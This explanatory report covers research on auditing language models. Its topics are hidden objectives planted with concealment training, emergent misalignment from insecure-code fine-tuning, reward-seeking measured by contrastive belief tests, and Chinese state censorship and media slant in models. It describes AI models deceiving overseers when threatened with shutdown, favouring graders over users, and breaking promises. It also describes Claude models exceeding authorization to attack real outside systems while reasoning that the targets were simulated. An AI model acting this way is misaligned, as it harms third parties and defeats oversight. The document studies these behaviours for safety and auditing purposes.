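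It is hard to say which comparison method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers have tested two leading methods on different kinds of model and scored them differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which auditors had to pick the compromised model from a nearly identical pair. With hints, one group of methods identified the compromised image classifier every time. For language models, the researchers found that effective methods needed some hint about where to look.

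### Planted behaviours that are harder to find

One hidden objective in one model can't show which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, secretly favouring Russia's interests and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

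| Tools given to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| **Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue** | 58.0% |
| **Chat, plus a helper model that sets up conversations where the target writes the user's turn** | 53.2% |
| **Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the target's answers** | 51.6% |
| **Chat only** | 35.5% |
| **Chat, plus records of automated safety tests** | 30.9% |
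| **Chat, plus a tool that pushes the target's activity towards "honesty"** | 22.3% |

The last two tools made the agent worse. Models under the "honesty" tool often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Even accurate evidence did not always help. Sparse autoencoders found features about programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating.

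How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had milder training in concealment. Audits of these models succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on average. The hardest had learned from example conversations and had stronger training in concealment, and the average success rate fell to 22.2 percent. Anthropic's original model had learned about the errors from documents, which may partly explain why its teams did so well.

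Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues studied this effect more closely in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. Interpretability tools still found some versions far more easily than others. Quirks that models acquired during normal preference training, as a real tendency might arise, were often among the hardest to find. Contrary to the earlier warning about narrow training, mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with one tool, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

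The researchers also trained new models on answers that the quirky models had written. With the same tool, auditors identified the quirk in 16.3 percent of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1 percent for models that had learned the quirk directly. GPT-5.5 may have acquired its creature words similarly, from earlier models' answers. If so, auditors using tools that work well on planted objectives might have struggled to find the habit, although a simple word count revealed it.

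Making a model with a planted bias more realistic can make it easier or harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models with a racial bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among those with a gender bias, the models that remained better at ordinary conversation revealed less. When limited to chat, the auditor did best on models that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age when they explained their answers.

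### From planted objectives to deployed models

The game was easier than a real audit in several ways. The teams knew that something was wrong, and the red team gave them an example of it. The training data contained a written explanation of the objective. A reward that slightly favours flattery produces no such explanation for an auditor to find.

In another way the game was harder than many real cases, because Anthropic had trained its model to conceal the objective. Many real tendencies appear openly. ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within days, and nothing suggests that the model was hiding it. For a tendency like that, investigators need to explain a behaviour they can already see, and the most relevant part of Anthropic's work is the experiment that linked particular features to the chocolate the model added to recipes.

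Comparison methods are also hard to apply in practice. Szablewski and colleagues found that the best results generally required a reference model, and many leading models have no natural one. A company can keep copies of its model from each stage of training, but outsiders usually get only the finished model.

These limits matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If auditors detect 22 percent of the hidden objectives, the rate for the hardest AuditBench models, then 978 models pass and 78 of them still have one. That is a risk of 8 percent, only slightly lower than the 10 percent before the audit. If they detect 87 percent, the rate for the best tool on the easiest models, the remaining risk is about 1.4 percent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for deployed models, because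 nobody has a list of their hidden objectives.

### What an audit can show about origin

Anthropic's red team intended the model to seek high scores, so this objective was designed. The winning teams explained that the model had learned to exploit errors in reward models. That explanation would have been just as correct if the model had learned this by accident, at a company whose training data included articles about flawed reward models and whose own reward model had such flaws. The audit identified the model's objective, but an investigator who wants to know whether anyone intended it needs records from outside the model.

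The training data is one such record. A set of documents that the company generated itself, all describing the same 52 fictional errors, would be strong evidence of intent, because someone had to write the list of errors. Articles collected from the web along with billions of others would be weak evidence.

Reward records can be more direct evidence. In the open replication, each answer's score depended on how many of the listed errors it exploited, a rule that someone must have written deliberately. If a reward model had come to favour chocolate because the people who rated recipes liked it, the records would show high scores for chocolate but no rule that mentioned it. Like OpenAI's finding about goblins, that would point to an emergent tendency.

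Investigators can compare copies of a model from successive training stages to learn whose decisions to examine. If a behaviour first appears after preference training, they should start with the people who designed that stage. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is hard to attribute a feature of the fine-tuned model to the fine-tuning itself. One remedy is to change the data and the model separately and see which change alters the feature.

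Tools that trace a model's output to particular training documents are still unreliable. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) trained models on invented encyclopedia articles and tried to find the article behind each answer. Its best method scored 52.2 out of 100 for ranking the right article among its top ten candidates, compared with 37.3 for the best ordinary search method. The test covered only factual answers, and a habit such as flattery may be harder to trace because it may come from thousands of examples.

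Tracing methods can also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their preferred claim about the data. If a company reports that it traced a slant to harmless web pages, investigators should ask which other methods it tried and what the results were.

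## Emergent misalignment and reward-seeking: whether a side effect has become a goal

Anthropic's auditors were looking for a planted objective, but a model can also acquire a broad tendency without anyone planting it. Investigators then have to work out whether the tendency is only a habit or a goal the model pursues. In a well-known example from February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to express admiration for Nazis.

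### Insecure code and hostile answers

Evans (2025), a co-author of the study, describes the experiment in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. In each training example, a novice asks for simple Python code and receives an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. After the training, the researchers asked the model neutral questions on other subjects. When they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. Other answers gave dangerous advice without any warning. GPT-4o often answered normally, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers substantially more often.

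The researchers trained other models for comparison. One was trained on secure code and showed no misalignment. Another was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason, such as teaching a class, and it showed almost none. A third was trained to comply with harmful requests, as a "jailbroken" chatbot does. It behaved quite differently from the original insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests.

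The teaching version shows that the effect depends on what the insecure code implies about the assistant that wrote it, not on the code alone. Giving flawed code to a teacher as an example is helpful, but giving it to an unsuspecting novice is malicious. Evans suggests that each training step makes the model a little more malicious because a malicious assistant would be more likely to give novices insecure code.

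A simple calculation shows why the request makes a difference. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of two characters, one helpful and one malicious, and that the malicious one has a weight of p. The chance that the model writes a particular piece of insecure code is

P(code) = p × P(code | malicious) + (1 − p) × P(code | helpful).

Suppose also that the malicious character would give a novice this code 50 percent of the time, and the helpful one 1 percent. Raising p, the probability of the malicious character, from 1 to 10 percent then raises P(code), the probability that the model writes the code, from about 1.5 to 5.9 percent. Training makes the example answers more probable, so it pushes p up. If a teacher asks for the code, both characters might write it 50 percent of the time. P(code) is then 50 percent whatever p is, so training on those answers doesn't push p up. These numbers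 are invented, and a real network need not contain two separate characters.

This account does not yet explain why the model became hostile outside programming. It could have fitted the examples equally well by becoming malicious only when asked for code. Evans answers that nothing in the training data worked against a general change, since every example showed the assistant behaving badly. In their goblin experiments, Zhao and colleagues did work against such a change by penalizing the model for changing its ordinary answers, and the habit then appeared mostly under the training prompt.

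Several further results fit this explanation:

- The models gave more harmful answers when the researchers phrased unrelated questions to look like the coding requests. The change was therefore general but strongest near the training data.
- When the training examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase, the model gave harmful answers only when the trigger was present. Here the data did give the model a reason to keep the two kinds of behaviour apart.
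- Models that had never gone through training on human preferences showed the same effect, so it does not depend on that stage of training.
- Code is not essential. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned on those sequences without the instruction. The sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the resulting model also gave misaligned answers.

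Betley and colleagues deliberately trained a model on insecure code, and its hostility to humans was an emergent tendency they had not chosen. Evans hopes researchers will learn to predict such effects before discovering them by accident. A company that fine-tuned a model on undisclosed security flaws today could less plausibly claim to be surprised if the model became hostile, because the published result makes that side effect foreseeable.

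### What would count as a goal

A tendency can be broad without being a goal. Someone with a bad temper may be rude to colleagues, neighbours and waiters without trying to achieve anything by it. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish a goal from such a habit.

The first is persistence across settings. A model that pursues a result should do so even in settings very different from its training. Anthropic's planted objective, for example, led its model to exploit errors that it had never practised exploiting. But habits can spread too. OpenAI's models used creature words such as "goblin" well outside the Nerdy personality, and nobody has suggested that they did so in pursuit of a goal.

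Habit is a less likely explanation when a system switches to a new tactic that produces the same result. If engineers stop Marlow from asking closing questions and it finds another way to prolong conversations, prolonging them is probably its goal. The evidence is stronger if training never directly rewarded the new tactic.

A goal and a habit often produce the same behaviour until something forces a choice, so the most informative evidence comes from conflicts. Researchers can set the suspected goal against the user's wishes or the developer's rules and see which one the model gives up. They also need to know how the model interprets the situation, because a model that breaks a rule it judges inapplicable has not shown that it prefers the goal to the rule.

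The insecure-code model passes the first test, since its hostility appeared on many subjects, but it does less well on the others. It refused most harmful requests, which is odd for a model whose goal is to cause harm, since complying would have been an easy way to do so.

A later experiment comes closer to showing a goal. The researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, on harmful medical advice. When they told it they were going to shut it down, it sometimes offered a command it apparently expected to fail, and its written reasoning described a plan to deceive them. The training examples had not explicitly mentioned deception, so the deception looks like a new means to an end. But the model did not do this every time, and Evans described the work as early. For now, a change in the model's general character explains the results better than a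 stable aim of harming people.

### Setting the grader against the user

Reinforcement learning gives a model something more obvious to pursue, the reward. *Reward-seeking* means choosing an action because the model expects the grader to score it highly, even if the user or developer wants something else. The grader may be a reward model or a program that checks answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, gives an example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but some apparently stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

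Reasoning like this is suggestive but a poor basis for measurement, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes does not always match what it does. Researchers could put a claim about the grader into many prompts and compare the answers, but models may distrust claims made in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs through fine-tuning. They train it on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treat a claim about the grader as fact, much as Anthropic did when it planted its objective.

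Their example concerns two ways to build a list in Python. A *for-loop* adds items one at a time over several lines, and a *list comprehension* does the same job in a single expression. Suppose a model reads many documents reporting that graders reward comprehensions, and then writes more comprehensions. It may be seeking the reward. Or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, since a sensible company would build a grader to reflect what users want. In that case it is trying to serve the user. Or the documents may just have made comprehensions come to mind more easily.

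To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tune two copies of the same model. The first copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that the user prefers for-loops. The second learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader rewards them and the user does not) − (share of comprehensions when the user prefers them and the grader does not).

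With invented figures, the calculation would work like this:

| What the model does | First copy: grader rewards comprehensions | Second copy: user prefers comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly follows the grader** | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| **Mostly follows the user** | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| **Follows neither, but likes comprehensions** | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

A general preference for comprehensions raises both shares equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The effect of having read about comprehensions also cancels, because both copies read about both styles. And a model whose goal is to serve the user can no longer infer that the user shares the grader's preference, because the documents state that the user wants the opposite.

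The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's leadership in place of the user, and with an invented European Union regulation as a less prominent authority. They also set these other authorities against each other. If training had made the model more obedient to everyone, those gaps could have grown as well.

The version in which the grader conflicts with the user is the most useful for ruling out helpfulness as the motive. A model that follows the grader over OpenAI's leadership may still assume that doing so serves the user.

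### What the test found

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small and comparatively flat. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

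Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Which version a copy had learned affected its honesty much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one. The result was similar in an evaluation that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

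A conflict like this can reveal a goal. If the late checkpoint had kept its promise because it valued honesty, changing what the grader rewards should have made little difference. A model that keeps promises to please the grader can pass an honesty test and then break its promises when it thinks nobody is grading.

Nobody knows the motives of o3's checkpoints, so the researchers checked the method on models whose training gave a better idea of what to expect. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version showed a large gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please. They also tested models that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. One, based on gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified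 model. Another, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not absorbed the cheating as deeply.

The figure of 33 suggests that a model can favour the grader without special training in cheating. It also makes the size of a single gap hard to interpret. Fine-tuning may teach facts about graders more effectively than facts about users, which would produce a gap even in a model that doesn't particularly seek reward. This is a weaker explanation for the growth of o3's gap, because every checkpoint went through the same procedure. Still, later checkpoints had much more experience of grading, so they may have learned the documents about graders more easily. Testing how well each copy remembered both claims would help to rule this out.

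The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself, so a large gap on the test does not show which of these goals a model has. The results also come from checkpoints without safety training, so they do not establish how much the released o3 sought reward.

Cheating in a way that raises reward is also different from seeking reward. A model may have learned a habit of skipping difficult software tests, which happens to raise its score, without representing a grader at all. Another model may pursue a high score and behave well because it predicts that the grader rewards good behaviour. The contrastive test can distinguish these two models, while a count of cheating incidents would misclassify both.

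OpenAI did not intend its models to obey graders over users. Reward-seeking is an emergent tendency of training on rewards. Now that OpenAI has measured it, it is also a foreseen side effect of any similar training run. Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, and they recommend testing for it during training. They warn that punishing misbehaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model more about what graders reward.

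### Mistaken about its surroundings, or careless of harm

In 2026 investigators faced a similar ambiguity after Claude models attacked outsiders' systems during security tests. The tests required a model to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that its most serious case caused no real-world harm.

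The models often wrote that their targets were part of a simulation. If they believed this, learning that the targets were real might have stopped them, but it would have made no difference if they did not care whether the targets were real. In August, AISI was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

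In July, Anthropic favoured the first explanation for its own incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. In September, it withdrew that judgment, admitting it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could have recognized the real internet. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent as real, treated 72 percent as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

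The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but the comparison somewhat overstates its bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, and they had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access. A model that trusted its instructions had some reason to interpret odd results as part of an exercise.

A better test is to change the evidence the model sees. Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, added signs that the system was real, and let the model continue. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, the same as before. If it had been attacking because it honestly believed the target wasn't real, the added signs should have reduced the attacks.

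Mythos 5 did change course when the researchers added an unambiguous notice that the system was live on the public internet. It abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have treated any uncertainty about whether the system was live as permission to continue.

The same method produced a different diagnosis for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Opus 4.7 was mistaken about its authorization, which it had hardly considered. It usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Extra evidence that the company was real reduced the share of replays that touched the company's systems only from 69 to 67 percent. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share to 23 percent, and a direct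 note from the operator cut it to zero.

### What the model said and what it did

AISI tested the gap between what Mythos 5 says and what it does more directly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that replaces earlier parts of a long task when the full record becomes too long for the model. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the person Mythos 5 was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then ran two continuations of each edited version. In one, the model resumed its task in a simulated environment, and in the other, they asked it directly about the target and the limits of the exercise.

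With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section forbidding the attack outright, the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. This suggests that the prohibition restrained it far more than information about harm did.

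This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain notice stopped the model, but the position of the information may explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work, where the model's tendency to continue what it was doing may have outweighed them. That looks more like a habit of carrying on than a settled preference for doing harm.

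Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's reasons for thinking its target was simulated, many of which were poor. For instance, it took signs that the target used AI coding tools as evidence that the target was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use them. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. If the errors were random, some would have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made these invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

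The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning that favours whichever conclusion allows the task to continue. The pattern fits, but a model that had accepted the simulation theory early could also misread later evidence to match it, even without a motive to continue the task. The answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions give some support to motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent.

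Evidence from inside the model is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Of 234 actions that Mythos 5 had explicitly described as taking place in a simulation, the tool described the internal activity accompanying 44 as registering something real. The tool can invent descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive.

### What the models were pursuing

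The incidents show some signs of a goal, most likely finishing the assigned task. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises with different details, and Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs, so the behaviour persisted beyond the original incident. When it did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A model that stops only because of practical obstacles may go further when they are smaller.

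The models also looked for new means. An internal Anthropic research model lost its assigned target when the exercise shut that target down, and it found other systems instead. In replays, researchers gave it unmistakable evidence that these systems were real. It left them alone every time, but then always searched for other targets that it could regard as simulated.

The model was less single-minded under conflict. When researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. In a separate incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit but failed because of another configuration error, then tried seven more times before the session ended. These two models pursued the task, but apparently not unconditionally, and they persisted partly because they could not quit. Mythos 5 may differ, since it was the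 most willing of the tested models to act against outsiders.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court distinguished legislators who act because of a harm from those who act in spite of it. The models seem to have acted in spite of the harm to outsiders. The harm is the same either way, but the remedy differs. Engineers need to make models give more weight to harm and permission while they work, and there is no sign of a goal of causing damage that they would also have to remove.

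Anthropic wanted its models to persist at difficult tasks, so persistence was a designed objective. Nobody at the company is known to have wanted them to attack outsiders. Anthropic had earlier reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, which makes the general tendency a foreseen side effect, but its tests before release had given no sign of anything this severe.

It remains uncertain what in training causes the biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because such models finish more tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic, which could examine its own training runs, found examples of biased reasoning in them. These examples did not become more common as training went on, which counts against a simple version of the theory. Adding more alignment training reduced the bias,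 so having too little of it earlier may matter as much as what the earlier training rewarded.

Newer models attack outsiders much less often in these simulations. Mythos 5.1 tried to complete an attack in 0.3 percent of AISI's runs. But it and other recent Claude models suspect far more often that they are taking an alignment test, so the improvement may partly reflect better detection of tests. Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward staying within a task's limits while its developer wants the task finished, and teach another copy the reverse. If only the first copy left outsiders alone, its restraint would depend on what it had learned that graders reward.

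## Chinese political topics: censorship, training data and insecure code

Chinese language models often refuse to discuss subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet, Taiwan and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. American models answer questions about China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. One Chinese model may also write less secure code for groups that the government opposes.

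The refusals look designed, and the favourable answers probably come from training data. Nobody has established whether the insecure-code effect is real or, if it is, what causes it.

### Refusals by Chinese models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. The table gives refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

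| Model | Country | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **BaiChuan** | China | 60% |
| **DeepSeek** | China | 36% |
| **Ernie Bot** | China | 32% |
| **ChatGLM** | China | 10% |
| **Llama2-uncensored** | United States | 2.8% |
| **GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o** | United States | 0% |

The gap in accuracy was smaller. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A model trained on little text about Liu might produce the same error, so errors are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals are.

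Refusals could also come from the training data. Censors have removed a lot of material from Chinese websites, and a model that learned from what remained might avoid the same subjects. If this were the whole explanation, refusals should depend mostly on the language of the question. DeepSeek would refuse often in Chinese and rarely in English, and GPT-4o would also refuse often in Chinese.

Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese, so the training data may play some part. But the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. A developer's decision to restrict a subject would affect its model in both languages, which is roughly what they observed. The comparison is not conclusive, because a habit learned from Chinese text can carry over into English. However, web pages rarely contain an AI assistant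 apologizing for being unable to answer, so the refusals more likely come from later training or a filter.

Thirty of the questions covered less sensitive topics that Chinese websites discuss openly, and the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. That counts against the idea that Chinese models refuse because they are less capable or because their customers want something different. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they refuse because of gaps in their training data, since those gaps would also be largest on sensitive topics.

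Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the refusals. They compared existing models at particular times and could not observe the same company with and without the rules. ChatGLM, which predates China's 2023 rules for generative AI, refused least often of the four Chinese models, but its academic origins might also explain the difference.

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but those from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. If both were the same model, the difference must come from the software or instructions around it. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot erase whole conversations after certain questions. A language model cannot delete a user's chat history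 by itself, so somebody must have written code to do it.

### China's rules as evidence of intent

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. According to Pan and Xu, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Companies must also screen for illegal content and retrain models to prevent it. The regulator can fine companies or shut them down. It reported that 238 services completed registration in 2024.

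These rules are strong evidence of what the government wants, but they do not show what any company did in response. The regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign is more direct evidence of that. According to the report, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and two other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu tested BaiChuan's model from 2023, so changes from that campaign cannot explain its 60 percent refusal rate. A regulator also has an interest in reporting that companies obey it.

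Enforcement may be uneven. China adopted a more detailed national standard in 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a 2026 English translation with commentary, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The rules, the pattern of refusals and the deleted conversations are together good evidence that political censorship is a designed objective of the Chinese government and the companies that carry it out. A company that builds a filter to avoid punishment still intends the filter to work, even though some of its staff may dislike the rules.

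Some of the censorship was probably not intended. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. It is hard to see why a regulator would want that, so the refusal is probably an emergent tendency of training or filtering designed for other questions. It also looks more like a reaction to particular words than a sign that the model has the goal of protecting the Communist Party, since refusing travel advice does not help the Party.

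### State media in training data

American companies do not have to follow China's rules, but their models can learn from text that the Chinese government wrote. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They call this material *state-coordinated media*.

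1. They searched CulturaX, a public dataset of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with the state-coordinated articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.
2. They gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of them almost word for word, which suggests that they had seen the phrases in training.
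3. They trained an open model on scripted news and measured how its answers changed.
4. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.
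5. They repeated the comparison with questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern in several commercial models.
6. They compared answers about 37 countries in English and in each country's main language. Answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

Only the training experiment changed a model's training data and observed the result. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text, and trained it further on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. These were either scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media, or ordinary web text. The researchers matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They chose web text of similar length and removed state-coordinated material from it.

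They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents and gave every copy the same English-language training in answering questions. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a model that had received the English training but none of the extra Chinese documents. The researchers calculated

win rate = answers more favourable to China's government than the comparison model's ÷ all answers compared.

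A win rate of 50 percent would mean that the Chinese documents had made no difference. Training on only 6,400 scripted articles raised the rate to almost 80 percent. The other documents raised it by less. The ordinary web text shows how much of the change comes from training on any Chinese text, and the unscripted news shows how much comes from training on coverage of the same events. The scripted articles' additional effect therefore probably comes from how the government presents those events.

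The models clearly differed in some answers. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text said that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country. The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

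The experiment shows that state media can cause a slant, but not how much of the slant in commercial models comes from state media. The scripted articles came near the end of Llama 2's training, when new examples tend to have more influence, and its training data included little other Chinese text to balance them. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train their products.

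The language gap in commercial models has other possible causes. For example, people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to state media. The studies are more convincing together because they show that state media material is in the training data, that models memorise it and that it can shift answers in the direction observed.

Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China for 99 percent of their questions, in both languages. Like Pan and Xu's results, this suggests that a model's answers depend on its developer as well as on the language of the question.

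### Who designed a slant that came from the web

Suppose the cooking helpline whose transcripts were used to train Marlow had required its staff to praise one brand of flour. Marlow would probably praise the flour too. The helpline designed the praise to influence its callers, and may never have heard of Marlow. Marlow's company did not design the praise, but could have found it by reading the transcripts.

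The Chinese government is in much the same position as the helpline. It wants its media to create favourable opinions, so the slant in the articles is a designed objective. Waight and colleagues believe the government's influence on language models has so far been indirect and unintentional. For the American developers, the slant in their models is an emergent tendency, as nothing suggests they wanted it. It has also been a foreseen side effect since the *Nature* study appeared, and perhaps since 2021, when two of the study's authors published research on censored encyclopedias and language software.

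Developers can choose to filter such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. They also treated Russian text on some subjects with extra caution, because Russian law suppresses opposing views and leaves mostly the official view online. A company that collects web text without such a filter has also made a choice, though perhaps without thinking about it.

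Filtering state media out of training data is difficult. Only 12 percent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news website, so a list of banned sites would miss most of the copied text. For some languages, filtering would also remove text that is already scarce. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, a language with little text online. Even a filter that caught all the copied text would not restore the text that censors have deleted.

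A government could also start publishing articles to influence language models. The resulting slant would then be a designed objective of that government, even if the developer's data and training methods stayed the same. An investigator who examined only the developer's records could not detect the change.

### Insecure code for sensitive groups

Political content can appear in a request that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether irrelevant details affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks. They varied the system prompt to say, for example, that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of the prompt and repeated each request five times:

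50 tasks × 121 versions × 5 repetitions = 30,250 requests.

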